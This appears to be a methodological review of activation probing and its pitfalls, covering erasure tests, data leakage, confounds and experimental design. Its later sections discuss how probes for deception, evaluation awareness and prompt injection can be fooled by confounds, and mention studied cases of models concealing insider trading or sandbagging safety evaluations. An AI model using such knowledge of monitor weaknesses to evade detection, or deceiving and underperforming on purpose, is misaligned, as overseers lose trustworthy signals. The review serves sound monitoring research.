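*Cosine Misleads* (Zhang, Fang and Liang, 2026) examines an auxiliary loss applied directly to a model's activations, with no separate head. Before answering a question about an image, the models in the study produce several latent tokens, which are vectors that the model feeds back into itself in place of words. The auxiliary loss trains these tokens to match an encoding of the relevant part of the image. Other researchers have often used how closely they match, measured by cosine similarity, as a sign of quality.

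They trained five variants on the same backbone and data for the same number of steps. They then corrupted the latents at run time by zeroing them, adding noise at one of three levels, or replacing them with latents from another question. The table gives accuracy on V*Bench, a visual search test with 191 questions.

| Variant | Cosine similarity | Accuracy | Largest change under corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
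| Baseline | 0.555 | 70.2% | −2.6 points |
| Noise added to inputs in training | 0.556 | 71.7% | −2.6 points |
| Auxiliary loss removed after step 1,500 | 0.464 | 69.6% | +2.1 points |
| Latents in two stages | 0.777 | 57.1% | +2.1 points |
| Latents in three stages | 0.769 | 57.1% | +4.2 points |

Corrupting the latents never changed accuracy by more than 4.2 points, and the largest change was an improvement. But the two staged variants were 13 points less accurate than the baseline, so the latents' content at run time can't explain most of the difference. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the auxiliary loss acts mainly by changing weights that the model also uses for everything else.

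This is plausible, but they reach it by elimination. No arm uses latent tokens without ever applying the auxiliary loss. A stop-gradient wouldn't help, because without a separate head the auxiliary loss would have nothing to train. The variant closest to the missing arm drops the loss partway through and ends only 0.6 points below the baseline. The staged variants also change how the latents are organized and which image regions they should match, and these changes could also have lowered their accuracy.

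The smaller corruption effects are too uncertain to interpret. One V*Bench question is worth about 0.5 points. When Zhang and colleagues swapped in latents from other questions, the baseline improved by 1.6 points and the noise-trained variant fell by 0.5. They treat the opposite signs as a meaningful difference between the variants, but the scores changed by only three questions and one question, respectively.

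The paper's main result is a correlation of −0.94 between cosine similarity and accuracy across five variants. These five points aren't independent, because the two staged variants have nearly the same design and results, so the usual significance threshold for five points, an absolute correlation of about 0.88, doesn't apply. Among the three unstaged variants, those with higher cosine similarity were slightly more accurate. The correlation therefore mostly reflects a single difference between the staged and unstaged variants. The paper warns that five variants can't establish the strength of the relationship.

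The results are still a good reason not to measure quality by cosine similarity alone, because a model can match its auxiliary target closely while answering less accurately.

### Erasing what a head reads

Corrupting a whole vector removes everything in it. To test whether a model uses one particular property, researchers can erase only the part of the activation that a head reads. If w is a linear head's direction, scaled to length 1, the erased activation is

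h′ = h − (w · h) w

Now w · h′ = 0 for every input, so the head gives them all the same score. The researchers run the rest of the model on h′ and check whether its behaviour changes.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a general test. They erased grammatical properties from the last layer of BERT and measured how well it could still predict words. The procedure has four steps:

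1. Train a linear probe for the property and erase the directions it uses.
2. Train a new probe on the erased activations, erase its directions too, and repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.
3. Run the rest of the model on the result.
4. Erase the same number of random directions from the original activations and compare.

The random directions are necessary because removing hundreds of BERT's 768 dimensions would damage the model regardless of what those dimensions encoded. BERT's word prediction accuracy was about 94% before any erasure.

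| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions erased | Word prediction, property erased | Word prediction, random directions erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could predict whether a word started a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. But erasing this information didn't make BERT's predictions worse, so BERT wasn't using it at that layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT had already used it in earlier layers.

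They also checked whether the erasure had removed more than the intended property by giving the model the correct labels as an extra input and retraining its output step. For the 45 tags, accuracy recovered to 92.7%. For another property, each word's grammatical relation to the rest of the sentence, it recovered only to 73.8%, so the erasure had removed other useful information.

Later work confirms that the original method is not selective enough. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test on three properties. For two of them, erasing random directions did more damage than erasing the property. They then tried mean projection, which erases, for each class, the direction from the average of the other classes to the average of that class.

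For the 45 tags, mean projection erased 45 directions, while their run of the original method had erased 765. Word prediction accuracy fell from 94.1% to 65.4% with mean projection, but only to 93.9% when 45 random directions were erased. BERT seems to use part of speech, but the original method's drop to 14.6% greatly exaggerated how much. A third method, LEACE, which provably removes everything a linear probe could use, gave results similar to mean projection's.

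The random control has to match the erasure in size. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), erasing a truth probe's direction changed a model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements, compared with 0.7% for random features. But the random features came from a sparse autoencoder and were matched to a different test in the paper, which erased 16 features at a time. A closer control would be to erase random directions that carry as much of the activations' variation as the probe's direction does.

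### Redundant copies

When erasing a direction has no effect, the model may be using another copy of the same information. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example in which a layer stores a property y twice, so h = (y, y), and the probe reads only the first copy. Erasing the probe's direction leaves (0, y). If the model uses the second copy, its behaviour stays the same, even though that behaviour depends entirely on y. A model that uses the first copy fails, although y is still in the layer.

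Retraining the probe after the erasure reveals both problems, because the new probe will detect the second copy. Jiang ran this check on small models trained to track a changing state, such as how many brackets are open. In one model, erasing the probe's direction reduced the model's accuracy on the task by almost a third, but a retrained probe still had perfect accuracy.

Erasing a single direction can also make a model seem not to use information that it relies on. Jiang fine-tuned Mamba, a pretrained language model, to track whether a count is odd or even. Erasing one direction lowered its accuracy by only 0.02%, but erasing directions repeatedly until linear probes failed destroyed almost all of its performance. Across the tests on two pretrained models, this fuller erasure removed 71% and 89% of their accuracy, while erasing the same number of random directions removed less than 3%.

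What erasure leaves behind also depends on how the probe is trained. In the example, a probe that gave both copies equal weight would have the direction (1, 1)/√2, and erasing that direction would leave (0, 0). In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) encourage equal weighting by hiding a random subset of the activation's entries at each training step, so the probe can't rely on a single copy.

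They had good reason to expect redundancy in BERT, because each half of its activation vector contained nearly as much information about a word's position in the sentence's syntax tree as the whole vector did. They edited the activations, rather than erasing information from them, until the probe predicted a different grammatical structure, and then checked whether the model's output changed to match. With these probes, they found evidence that a question-answering version of BERT used syntax, which earlier probes had missed.

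Taken together, the model's behaviour and the retrained probe allow four readings:

| Behaviour, compared with erasing random directions | Retrained probe | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No extra damage | Still accurate | Nothing about use, because the model may read another copy |
| No extra damage | At chance | The model doesn't need linearly readable information about the property at this layer |
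| Extra damage | Still accurate | The model is sensitive to this direction, but the property is still available |
| Extra damage | At chance | The model uses the property, or something else that the erasure removed with it |

Even the second row has an exception, because later layers may rebuild the property from information the erasure left behind. When Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 part-of-speech tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. Erasing the property again at each later layer would prevent this rebuilding. Linear erasure can also miss information the model stores nonlinearly.

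Activation patching can also test whether the information is enough to produce a behaviour. As Barez and colleagues explain, it copies the part of the activation that the probe reads on one input into the model's run on another. If the output shifts accordingly, that part carries information the model can use. As before, a null result is inconclusive, because the model may be using a different copy of the information.

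These tests could show whether SafeKey's models use the safety information they learned to represent through training with the heads, but only if the tests are run at the right layers. The heads read the last layer's activations, mostly at tokens in the request and its restatement. In a standard transformer, later tokens can read what earlier layers computed for those tokens, but not the last layer's output. Erasing a head's direction at the last layer would therefore leave almost all of the reply unchanged, even if the model relied heavily on the same information in earlier layers. The tests would need new probes on the middle layers and would have to erase the information at those layers too.

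## Leakage and confounds in the data

Comparisons of heads and backbones hold the data fixed, so any fault in the data is present in every arm of the comparison. Suppose half of a developer's test requests also appear in the training set. A linear probe, an MLP and a retrained backbone can all score well by recognizing those requests, and swapping one for another won't reveal the leakage.

Subtracting one arm's score from another's doesn't always cancel the fault, because some arms benefit from it more than others. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tests an MLP probe and a perturbation-based detector on spotting a language model's wrong answers to questions about scientists. The table gives each detector's AUROC with the questions split at random and with all questions about the same person kept together.

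| Model | MLP, random split | Perturbation, random split | MLP, split by person | Perturbation, split by person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.904 | 0.917 | 0.765 | 0.908 |
| Mistral | 0.867 | 0.846 | 0.681 | 0.824 |
| Qwen | 0.863 | 0.887 | 0.713 | 0.861 |

The two detectors performed about equally on random splits, with the MLP ahead on Mistral, but the MLP trailed by more than 0.14 on every model when the data was split by person. It had apparently learned which scientists the model tended to make errors about.

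### Leakage and confounds

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and its target that arises from how researchers collect, sample or preprocess the data. They found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. They also re-examined studies of civil war prediction in which complex models had seemed far better than logistic regression. Once they corrected the leakage, the complex models were not substantially better.

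They list eight types. The examples below apply each one to a harm probe.

| Type of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No test set | The developer reports the score on the training requests |
| Preprocessing on all the data | The developer rescales activations with averages that include test requests |
| Feature selection on all the data | The developer picks neurons that separate the test requests well |
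| Duplicates | The same request is in both training and test |
| Illegitimate features | A probe meant to screen requests reads activations from the chatbot's refusal |
| Temporal leakage | The training set contains newer jailbreaks than the test set |
| Dependent samples | Training and test contain rewordings of one request |
| Sampling bias | The test set leaves out borderline requests |

Leakage between splits and confounds between classes are separate problems for probes. Leakage carries information from the test set into training or model selection. A confound is a difference between harmful and harmless requests other than harm, such as length, layout or source. Fixing one problem need not fix the other, so removing duplicates does not remove a difference in length. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) gives an example from a collection of homepages,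 where balancing the topics removed a topic confound but left material from the same snapshot in both training and test.

An ordinary held-out test can't expose a confound, because the training and test sets both contain it.

### When related examples cross the split

Activations can contain duplicates even when nobody copied an example. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) includes a control with two models fine-tuned on random splits of data unrelated to honesty. A probe distinguished them with an AUROC close to 1, although there should have been little difference to find. Some responses were so short or formulaic that their averaged activations were identical, and these duplicates appeared in both training and test folds. The researchers fixed this by keeping each cluster of duplicates in one fold.

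Paired data creates a less obvious kind of leakage. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) corrects its own earlier results from a probe that predicts which of two replies a person preferred. The probe reads the difference Δ between the replies' activations. Reversing the replies gives −Δ and the opposite label. The data included both orders as separate rows, and the first version of the study split the rows at random, so a pair could appear in both the training and test sets. Since w · (−Δ) = −(w · Δ) for a linear probe with weights w, a probe that had fitted one row also got the reversed row right. Its accuracy was 84.5% with this split, but between 56.5% and 61.5% when both rows stayed on the same side, depending on which activations the probe read and how the researchers truncated the text.

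Leakage can also lower a score. Another probe in that study judged single replies, and 74% of its test replies had their partner in the training set. The partner had the same conversation but the opposite label, so the probe tended to mislabel the test reply and scored 21.75%, far below chance. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports 24.4% accuracy at one layer with a random split and 56% with pairs kept together. The best layer reached about 88%, so a developer who chose a layer by the faulty scores could easily have picked a poor one.

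Researchers sometimes test a probe on altered versions of its training prompts instead of on new prompts. In *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026), a probe trained on plain-text prompts had an AUROC of 0.985 on encoded versions of the same prompts. The probe could have been recognizing individual prompts from training, so this score alone doesn't show that the model still represented harm in encoded text. The researchers therefore trained a probe on a random half of the prompts and scored it on encoded versions of each half separately, repeating this 200 times. The difference between each probe's two scores measures how much training on the same prompts helps.

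The effect of having related examples in both the training and test sets varies widely. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which probes for corrupted reasoning, found that keeping all variants of a problem in the same set changed AUROC by at most 0.003 on each of five models. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026), which studies classifiers that sort purchases into categories, found that allowing identical items in both sets inflated the accuracy of word-based classifiers by 0.8 to 8.6 percentage points. A developer can measure the effect by comparing results from a split that keeps related examples together with results from one that doesn't.

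### Evaluation or benchmark format

A probe meant to detect evaluation awareness can learn the layout of benchmark questions instead of their purpose, because the "deployment" prompts in its training data usually come from chat logs. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* separates the effects of layout and purpose by varying format and context independently.

| | Evaluation | Deployment |
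|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from three standard benchmarks | Chatbot requests that a language model rewrote as benchmark questions |
| Casual format | Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | First messages from real chatbot conversations |

The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the chatbot requests. To stop the probe from using length, the study sorted the benchmark questions into 30 length bins and drew the same number of chatbot requests for each bin, giving 1,076 prompts per class.

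The standard probe was trained only on benchmark-format evaluation prompts and casual deployment prompts, while the paired probe was trained on all four groups. Both are logistic regressions on the last token's activations in Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as "evaluation" at layer 24.

| Probe | Benchmark-format evaluation | Casual evaluation | Casual deployment | Benchmark-format deployment |
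|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Paired | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The other layers gave similar results. Rewriting chatbot requests in an academic tone, without changing their layout, had almost no effect on the standard probe, so it wasn't responding to formality.

Paired training clearly stopped the probe from relying on layout alone, but the probe may not have learned to detect evaluation. All the casual evaluation prompts came from one dialogue dataset and all the deployment prompts came from one collection of chats, so the paired probe could have learned to recognize the sources instead. An opening line of dialogue probably contains little to show that it belongs to a test. The paired probe also classified none of the AdvBench or HarmBench prompts as evaluation, although both collections exist to test models.

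The random 80/20 split could also cause leakage. The rewritten requests came from the same pool as the casual ones, so a request could be in the training set and its rewrite in the test set, with the same label. Holding out an entire source of evaluation prompts would better test whether the probe had learned the concept.

### Deception or text about deception

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B. One training set contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other contained replies to simple role-play scenarios. The paper then tested whether the probes could detect more realistic deception, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations. AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies,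 the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies.

The probe fired far less on the ordinary chat replies, which also served as a control, than on text from the deception scenarios. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest that it may partly detect text related to deception, whether or not the model is being deceptive. If so, a probe with a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary chat could have a much higher rate on honest conversations about fraud or lying.

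Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two of these probes on falsehoods that weren't meant to deceive. The probes flagged 87% to 100% of replies in which the model was being sarcastic, playing a game of wrong answers only, answering counterfactually or reciting an actor's line. But they flagged less than 36% of replies in which the model paraphrased or translated a lie from a story, so deceptive content alone didn't reliably trigger them. Averaging may have contributed to the low rate, since these replies also contained harmless explanations of the task.

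In many datasets for training lie detectors, the system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation) predicts the label. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, measured how much this affects probes. They collected true answers from a model acting as a helpful assistant, and false answers from the same model playing characters such as a flat-earther. They tested probes first with each answer under its own prompt, then with both answers under the character's prompt.

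Another test used formatting instructions. For example, the model might be told to answer in square brackets when the true answer was in round brackets and the false one was in square brackets. The figures below are AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B, with true answers as the positive class.

| How the researchers trained the probe | Separate prompts | Shared prompt | False answer obeys the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
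| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Asking "Did you lie?" afterwards | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' own training data | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first two rows replicate Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes. The shared prompt removes one confound but reverses two others, because the true answer is now both less likely and out of character. The activations may therefore still contain information about truth, despite the AUROC of 0.438. The last column suggests that the older probes partly track obedience.

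Von Klinski and colleagues' own probe did well partly because its training data included questions where the system prompt required the wrong answer. The probe may still depend on untested confounds. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three of their confound tests but scored 0.171 with the shared prompt.

The two research groups also label similar replies in opposite ways. Gupta and colleagues count a medieval peasant's false beliefs as honest role-play, which a probe should not flag. Von Klinski and colleagues count a flat-earther's claims as lies because they contradict what the model says by default, so a probe should flag them. A probe can't satisfy both definitions, so developers have to choose one before they can decide which differences between the classes are confounds.

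### Prompt injections and the conversation around them

A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material an AI agent reads, such as an email or web page. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) trained a probe to detect injected banners in screenshots. The probe's AUROC was 0.998 when the comparison screenshots had no banner. When they had gibberish banners of the same size, position and font, the 95% interval for the AUROC included 0.5, which is chance level. The 0.998 score is therefore not evidence that the probe could read the banners' content. It might still have had some ability to do so, because 20 test cases of each kind are too few to rule that out.

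For injections in text, a classifier that used only four position and length features had an AUROC of 1.000. One feature was the increase in prompt length over the same step without an attack, which a real monitor couldn't measure. The probes scored only 0.705 and 0.771 on this data. The classifier's perfect score therefore shows that these features reveal the attacks in this data, but not that the probes used them.

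*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studied six models acting as agents in simulated banking, office, chat and travel applications. The usual evaluation compares the moment just after an agent reads an injection with other moments in attacked conversations. On this comparison, a logistic regression on four measures of position and three of length had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, while probes scored 0.97 to 1.00.

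The researchers then made two kinds of harmless examples for comparison. A clean twin is the same moment in a run without an injection, and a look-alike has harmless text in the attack's formatting. They added both to the training data, along with attacks that lacked the formatting, and the last row below shows the results. The figures are medians over the six models, on new tasks in familiar applications.

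| Classifier and training data | AUROC against clean twins | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe, standard data | 0.87 | 80% | 98% |
| Regularized logistic regression, standard data | 0.92 | 59% | 95% |
| Same logistic regression, expanded data | 0.98 | 17% | 11% |

The usual evaluation couldn't distinguish the three classifiers, which all scored about 1.00. Changing the classifier helped somewhat, but most of the reduction in false alarms came from the data. Even with the expanded data, the new probe caught only 58% of unformatted attacks in unfamiliar applications at the default threshold, compared with 95% for the standard probe. This was mostly a threshold problem, because the new probe still ranked those attacks above their clean twins more reliably than the standard probe did (AUROC 0.85 versus 0.78).

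### Input length

Length can be a confound, as in the injection data, but a detector can also fail on long inputs when both classes are equally long. In *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, Ronchetti (2026) tested a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of 50 allowed and 50 disallowed examples, all at most 256 tokens long. Averaged over two models, its AUROC for harmful content fell from 0.742 on short prompts to 0.554 on prompts of more than 1,000 tokens. Using longer examples for longer prompts raised the long-prompt AUROC to 0.722, and also reading the activations at regular intervals raised it to 0.828. The original failure therefore didn't mean that the backbone had lost the information.

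On a second task, detecting answers that a source passage doesn't support, AUROC fell from 0.994 to 0.556. Length may not explain all of this drop. The short reference examples came from one dataset, and the longer ones that Ronchetti later added came from two others, so length and source were probably confounded in the test data too.

Length can account for signals that seem unrelated to it. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) examines ways of predicting whether a model has solved a mathematics problem. On open-ended problems, response length alone had an AUROC between 0.757 and 0.965. Counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" gave 0.807 for one model. Longer responses contain more of these words, and after the researchers subtracted the count that length predicted, AUROC fell to 0.474. Length is a legitimate signal for predicting errors, but a probe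 that predicts them only as well as length does may not have detected doubt.

### Choosing the best layer on the test set

A developer who tries every layer and reports the best test score has used the test set for training decisions. Suppose the test set has 200 requests, half of them harmful, and a model has 32 layers that contain no information about harm. Each layer's accuracy has an expected value of 50% and a standard error of

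√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. The highest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. The best layer would therefore appear to be about 7 points above chance, at 57%, and its ordinary 95% confidence interval would just exclude 50%.

The layers' errors aren't independent, because each layer builds on the last and all are tested on the same requests. If the errors of every pair of layers have correlation ρ, the expected gain from choosing the best layer is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.9, it falls from 7.3 points to 2.3. Neighbouring layers often have almost the same score. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, the top three candidate layers differed by less than 0.015 in partial correlation, the study's measure.

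The measured effects of selecting on test data are usually small. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) compared the best of 12 layers with a layer chosen on other folds, and the average accuracy difference on each task was between 0.001 and 0.019. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) covers 2,047 datasets and several forms of selection on test data, including choosing models and seeds, and reports AUROC gains of 0.013 to 0.045. Gains of that size matter when two backbones differ by only 0.03.

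Layer choice is also unstable. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) repeated the selection on 50 random splits of 444 programming tasks, and the most common choice was selected only 16 times. Neighbouring layers did about as well, so the selected layer is weak evidence of where a model stores the information.

### Removing the faults

The usual place to start is a group-wise split, which assigns whole groups of related examples to training, validation or test. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (2026) does this for replies to chatbot prompts:

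1. Standardize each prompt's characters, capitalization and spacing.
2. Merge exact copies of the same prompt and reply, and drop them if their labels conflict.
3. Compute a hash, a fixed code, from each standardized prompt.
4. Use the hash to send 70% of prompts to training, 15% to validation and 15% to test, along with all their replies.

Assigning prompts to splits with a hash keeps each prompt in the same split when the dataset grows, while a new random shuffle would move prompts between splits. The developer should then check that no group appears on both sides. This check only works if the group labels are right. *How Far Do Foundation Models Transfer to Infant Signals?* (2026) found no group on both sides of its splits of baby recordings, but the groups didn't correspond to individual babies or recordings, and slices of one long recording still appeared in both training and test.

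Deduplication catches some of what grouping misses. Exact file comparison isn't enough, since the same audit found 13 pairs of recordings with identical sound but different file hashes. For text, a developer can also look for requests with the same opening or very similar embeddings. Ronchetti, for example, removed test prompts that shared their first 200 characters with a reference example. A similarity threshold will still miss loose paraphrases, and if it is set too low, it may delete matched pairs that the developer needs.

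The next step is to match the classes on everything except the property of interest. For each harmful request, the developer can write a harmless one with the same topic, length and layout, and keep both on the same side of the split. If the classes come from different sources, their typography and other presentation should match too. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, the AUROC of a probe on captions fell from 0.996 to 0.730 when the researchers made the presentation consistent. Matching removes only the differences that someone has thought of, and it can introduce new ones. For instance, Kale and Vishwanath's clean twins are shorter than the attacks, and their simulated attackers reuse the same account details within an application.

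Holding out whole datasets helps detect confounds that the developer didn't anticipate. *Latent Undertow* (2026) trains probes for malicious prompts on 28 of 29 datasets and tests them on the remaining one, holding out each dataset in turn. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.25 to 0.30 across held-out datasets, compared with 0.01 across ordinary random folds. Only seven datasets contained both malicious and harmless prompts, so some of this spread may come from shifted scores rather than worse ranking, as with Wang and colleagues' probes.

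This test won't detect a confound that all the datasets share. Near-copies of a sample can also appear in several datasets. *bioLeak* (2026) flagged more than 20,000 near-duplicate pairs of samples in its medical data, many probably from patients who appeared in more than one study. Erasing the information that identifies a dataset is not a reliable fix either. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), removing the 16 directions that best predicted a prompt's source lowered performance on held-out datasets by 1.75 points overall. The effect ranged from a gain of 21.4 points on one dataset to a loss of 34.4 on another, probably because information about source and safety overlaps in the activations.

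Nested selection chooses the layer and other settings without using the test data. The developer divides the data into, say, five outer folds and holds one out. They run a separate cross-validation within the other four to choose the layer and regularization strength, then retrain with those choices and score the result once on the held-out fold. The final score is the average over all five folds. Both levels need group-wise splits, or related examples will influence the choice of layer. Nested selection can't correct for a confound or for decisions made after looking at the outer scores, such as redesigning the probe and trying again.

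These steps only control the data used to train the head, so they can't detect whether the backbone saw the test items during pretraining. A pretrained backbone may have memorized a public benchmark's questions and answers, which an untrained control can't have done. Part of the performance gap between them would then come from memorization that wouldn't help with new questions.

Detecting this kind of exposure is hard. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites evidence that methods based on the probability a model gives to a text perform near chance when the seen and unseen items are otherwise comparable. A published activation probe had an AUROC of 0.540 for items seen once and 0.519 for items seen twice. *Excess Separability* recommends that benchmark creators withhold a random subset of items from the public release. Researchers could then compare a probe's scores on the public and withheld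 items. Because the split is random, a difference too large to be chance would suggest that exposure to the public items had affected the score.

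## Crossing the factors, tuning fairly and measuring uncertainty

Even on clean data, changing one factor at a time can be misleading, because the effect of a better backbone may depend on which head is used with it. A factorial design avoids this by testing every combination of the factors.

### Two backbones and two heads

Suppose a developer trains a weak head and a strong head on a pretrained backbone, then on a copy of the backbone with random weights. The AUROCs below are invented.

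| | Weak head | Strong head | Effect of the strong head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random backbone | 0.60 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| Pretrained backbone | 0.85 | 0.90 | +0.05 |
| Effect of pretraining | +0.25 | +0.15 | |

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes two common designs that change one component at a time. Leave-one-out removes each component from the full system in turn. Here it would credit pretraining with 0.15 and the strong head with 0.05, which leaves a third of the total gain of 0.30 unexplained. Add-one-in starts from the baseline and adds the components in sequence, so the credit depends on the order. Pretraining gets 0.25 and the head 0.05 if pretraining is added first, but each gets 0.15 if the head is added first.

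These answers differ because the two factors interact. The interaction is the effect of the strong head on the pretrained backbone minus its effect on the random one:

interaction = (0.90 − 0.85) − (0.75 − 0.60) = −0.10

It is negative because the two improvements overlap. Separately they add 0.25 and 0.15, but together they add only 0.30.

One way to divide the gain is to average each factor's contribution over the two orders. Pretraining then gets (0.25 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.20 and the head gets (0.15 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.10. These shares add up to 0.30 only because averaging splits the overlap equally between the factors. The equal split is a convention, since the four scores don't show which factor the overlap belongs to. The shares can also be useless for decisions. For example, a developer who already has the pretrained backbone will gain 0.05 from the strong head, not 0.10.

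The size of an interaction also depends on the scale, as *CONCORD-Rec* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, notes about its own factorial experiment. If the developer counts the pairs that each detector ranks wrongly, the strong head cuts them from 40% to 25% on the random backbone and from 15% to 10% on the pretrained one. Those are relative reductions of 38% and 33%, so on this scale the head helps almost equally on both backbones. Reporting all four scores lets readers choose the comparison they need.

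Interactions can also be positive. If two components help only in combination, each seems useless when added alone and seems responsible for the entire gain when removed from the full system. Testing every combination reveals this, but the number of runs doubles with each added two-level factor. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) has four such factors and tests 8 of the 16 combinations, chosen so that two-way interactions don't distort the factors' main effects. This kind of design still can't separate some two-way interactions from each other, so it is a poor choice for testing whether a particular head suits a particular backbone.

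### Variance shares across 2,000 deception probes

When each factor has many options, researchers often use analysis of variance (ANOVA), which divides the variation in scores among the factors. In the two-by-two example, 76% of the variance comes from the backbone, 19% from the head and 5% from the interaction.

These percentages depend heavily on which options the researcher includes. Suppose the developer replaces the random backbone with an older pretrained one that scores 0.83 with the weak head and 0.88 with the strong one. The backbone's share of the variance then falls from 76% to 14%, even though the newer backbone and both heads are unchanged.

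*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used ANOVA on 2,000 linear probes for deception. Each probe learned to distinguish activations on the same factual statements under an honest and a dishonest system prompt. The probes differed in the pair of prompts, the set of facts, the tokens over which activations were averaged and the layer.

| Factor | Share of variance, Gemma 2 9B | Share of variance, Llama 3.3 70B |
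|---|---|---|
| System prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens averaged | 0.6% | 0.3% |

On Gemma, the remaining 23.6% was unexplained. Natarajan and colleagues concluded that prompts were the best place to look for improvements, which is reasonable given the options they tried. But they had 57 prompt pairs to draw on and tested only three layers. The prompts ranged from white lies to forgery, and seven pairs were controls about non-deceptive behaviour, such as joking. Adding very early layers would probably have raised the share attributed to layer.

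They also argue that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than particular content, partly because the training facts mattered so little. But every set of facts consisted of short factual statements, so the 2.5% doesn't show that training data is unimportant in general. Von Klinski and colleagues got very different lie detectors by changing the kind of training data.

The best prompt depended on the kind of deception, so the prompt and the test data interacted. On a dataset where models lied under pressure about facts they knew, the default prompts gave an AUROC of 0.374, and prompts about dishonesty under pressure gave 0.697. On a dataset where models tried to convince a user of something, the default prompts gave 0.984, and the best alternative gave 0.985.

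Choosing the best prompt separately for each of ten datasets raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, but the researchers used the test scores to choose. As a check, they chose the prompt on half of each dataset and ranked all 16 candidates on the other half. The chosen prompt came first 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so the interaction between prompt and dataset is at least partly real.

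### A random encoder against a pretrained one

An audit of seizure detection from EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity, shows how much crossing the factors can change a conclusion. In 2026, Dani and Liebe proposed a lightweight way to adapt pretrained EEG models to a new dataset. They retrained only the last block of the backbone, or encoder, on unlabelled recordings, using the model's original pretraining task, and then trained a linear probe to detect seizures.

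The reported gains on CHB-MIT, a public collection of EEG recordings, were very large. Adaptation raised AUROC (multiplied by 100) from 46.93 to 83.08 for a model called BIOT and from 54.14 to 83.67 for CBraMod, gains of 36.2 and 29.5 points.

In *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*, Johny and Sankoorikal (2026) ran the released code and wrote an independent version that matched it. No configuration they tried reproduced all the published scores, and they couldn't verify which settings had produced those scores. But they found two faults in the released code that could create large gains.

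The first fault was that, by default, the adapted model started from random weights, while the unadapted model it was compared with used the pretrained ones. The code loaded the pretrained weights before adaptation only if the user filled in a particular setting, and none of the supplied configuration files did so. Johny and Sankoorikal ran all four combinations of starting weights and adaptation. The table gives BIOT's AUROC on the original test patients.

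| Starting weights | Not adapted | Adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 55.0 | 54.4 |
| Random | 90.1 | 90.2 |

By default, the released code compares the top-left cell with the bottom-right cell, so two factors change at once. Adaptation made almost no difference in either row. The apparent gain came from replacing pretrained weights with random ones, which happened to work much better on these patients.

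### The wrong layer with dropout on

The second fault affected CBraMod. During pretraining, a final reconstruction layer converts the encoder's output back into pieces of the EEG signal. The probe read this layer's output instead of the encoder's. The code also left dropout on in the frozen backbone while the probe was training, which added random noise to the activations. Johny and Sankoorikal also crossed these two factors, this time without any adaptation.

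| What the probe reads | Dropout off | Dropout on |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder output | 92.00 | 87.12 |
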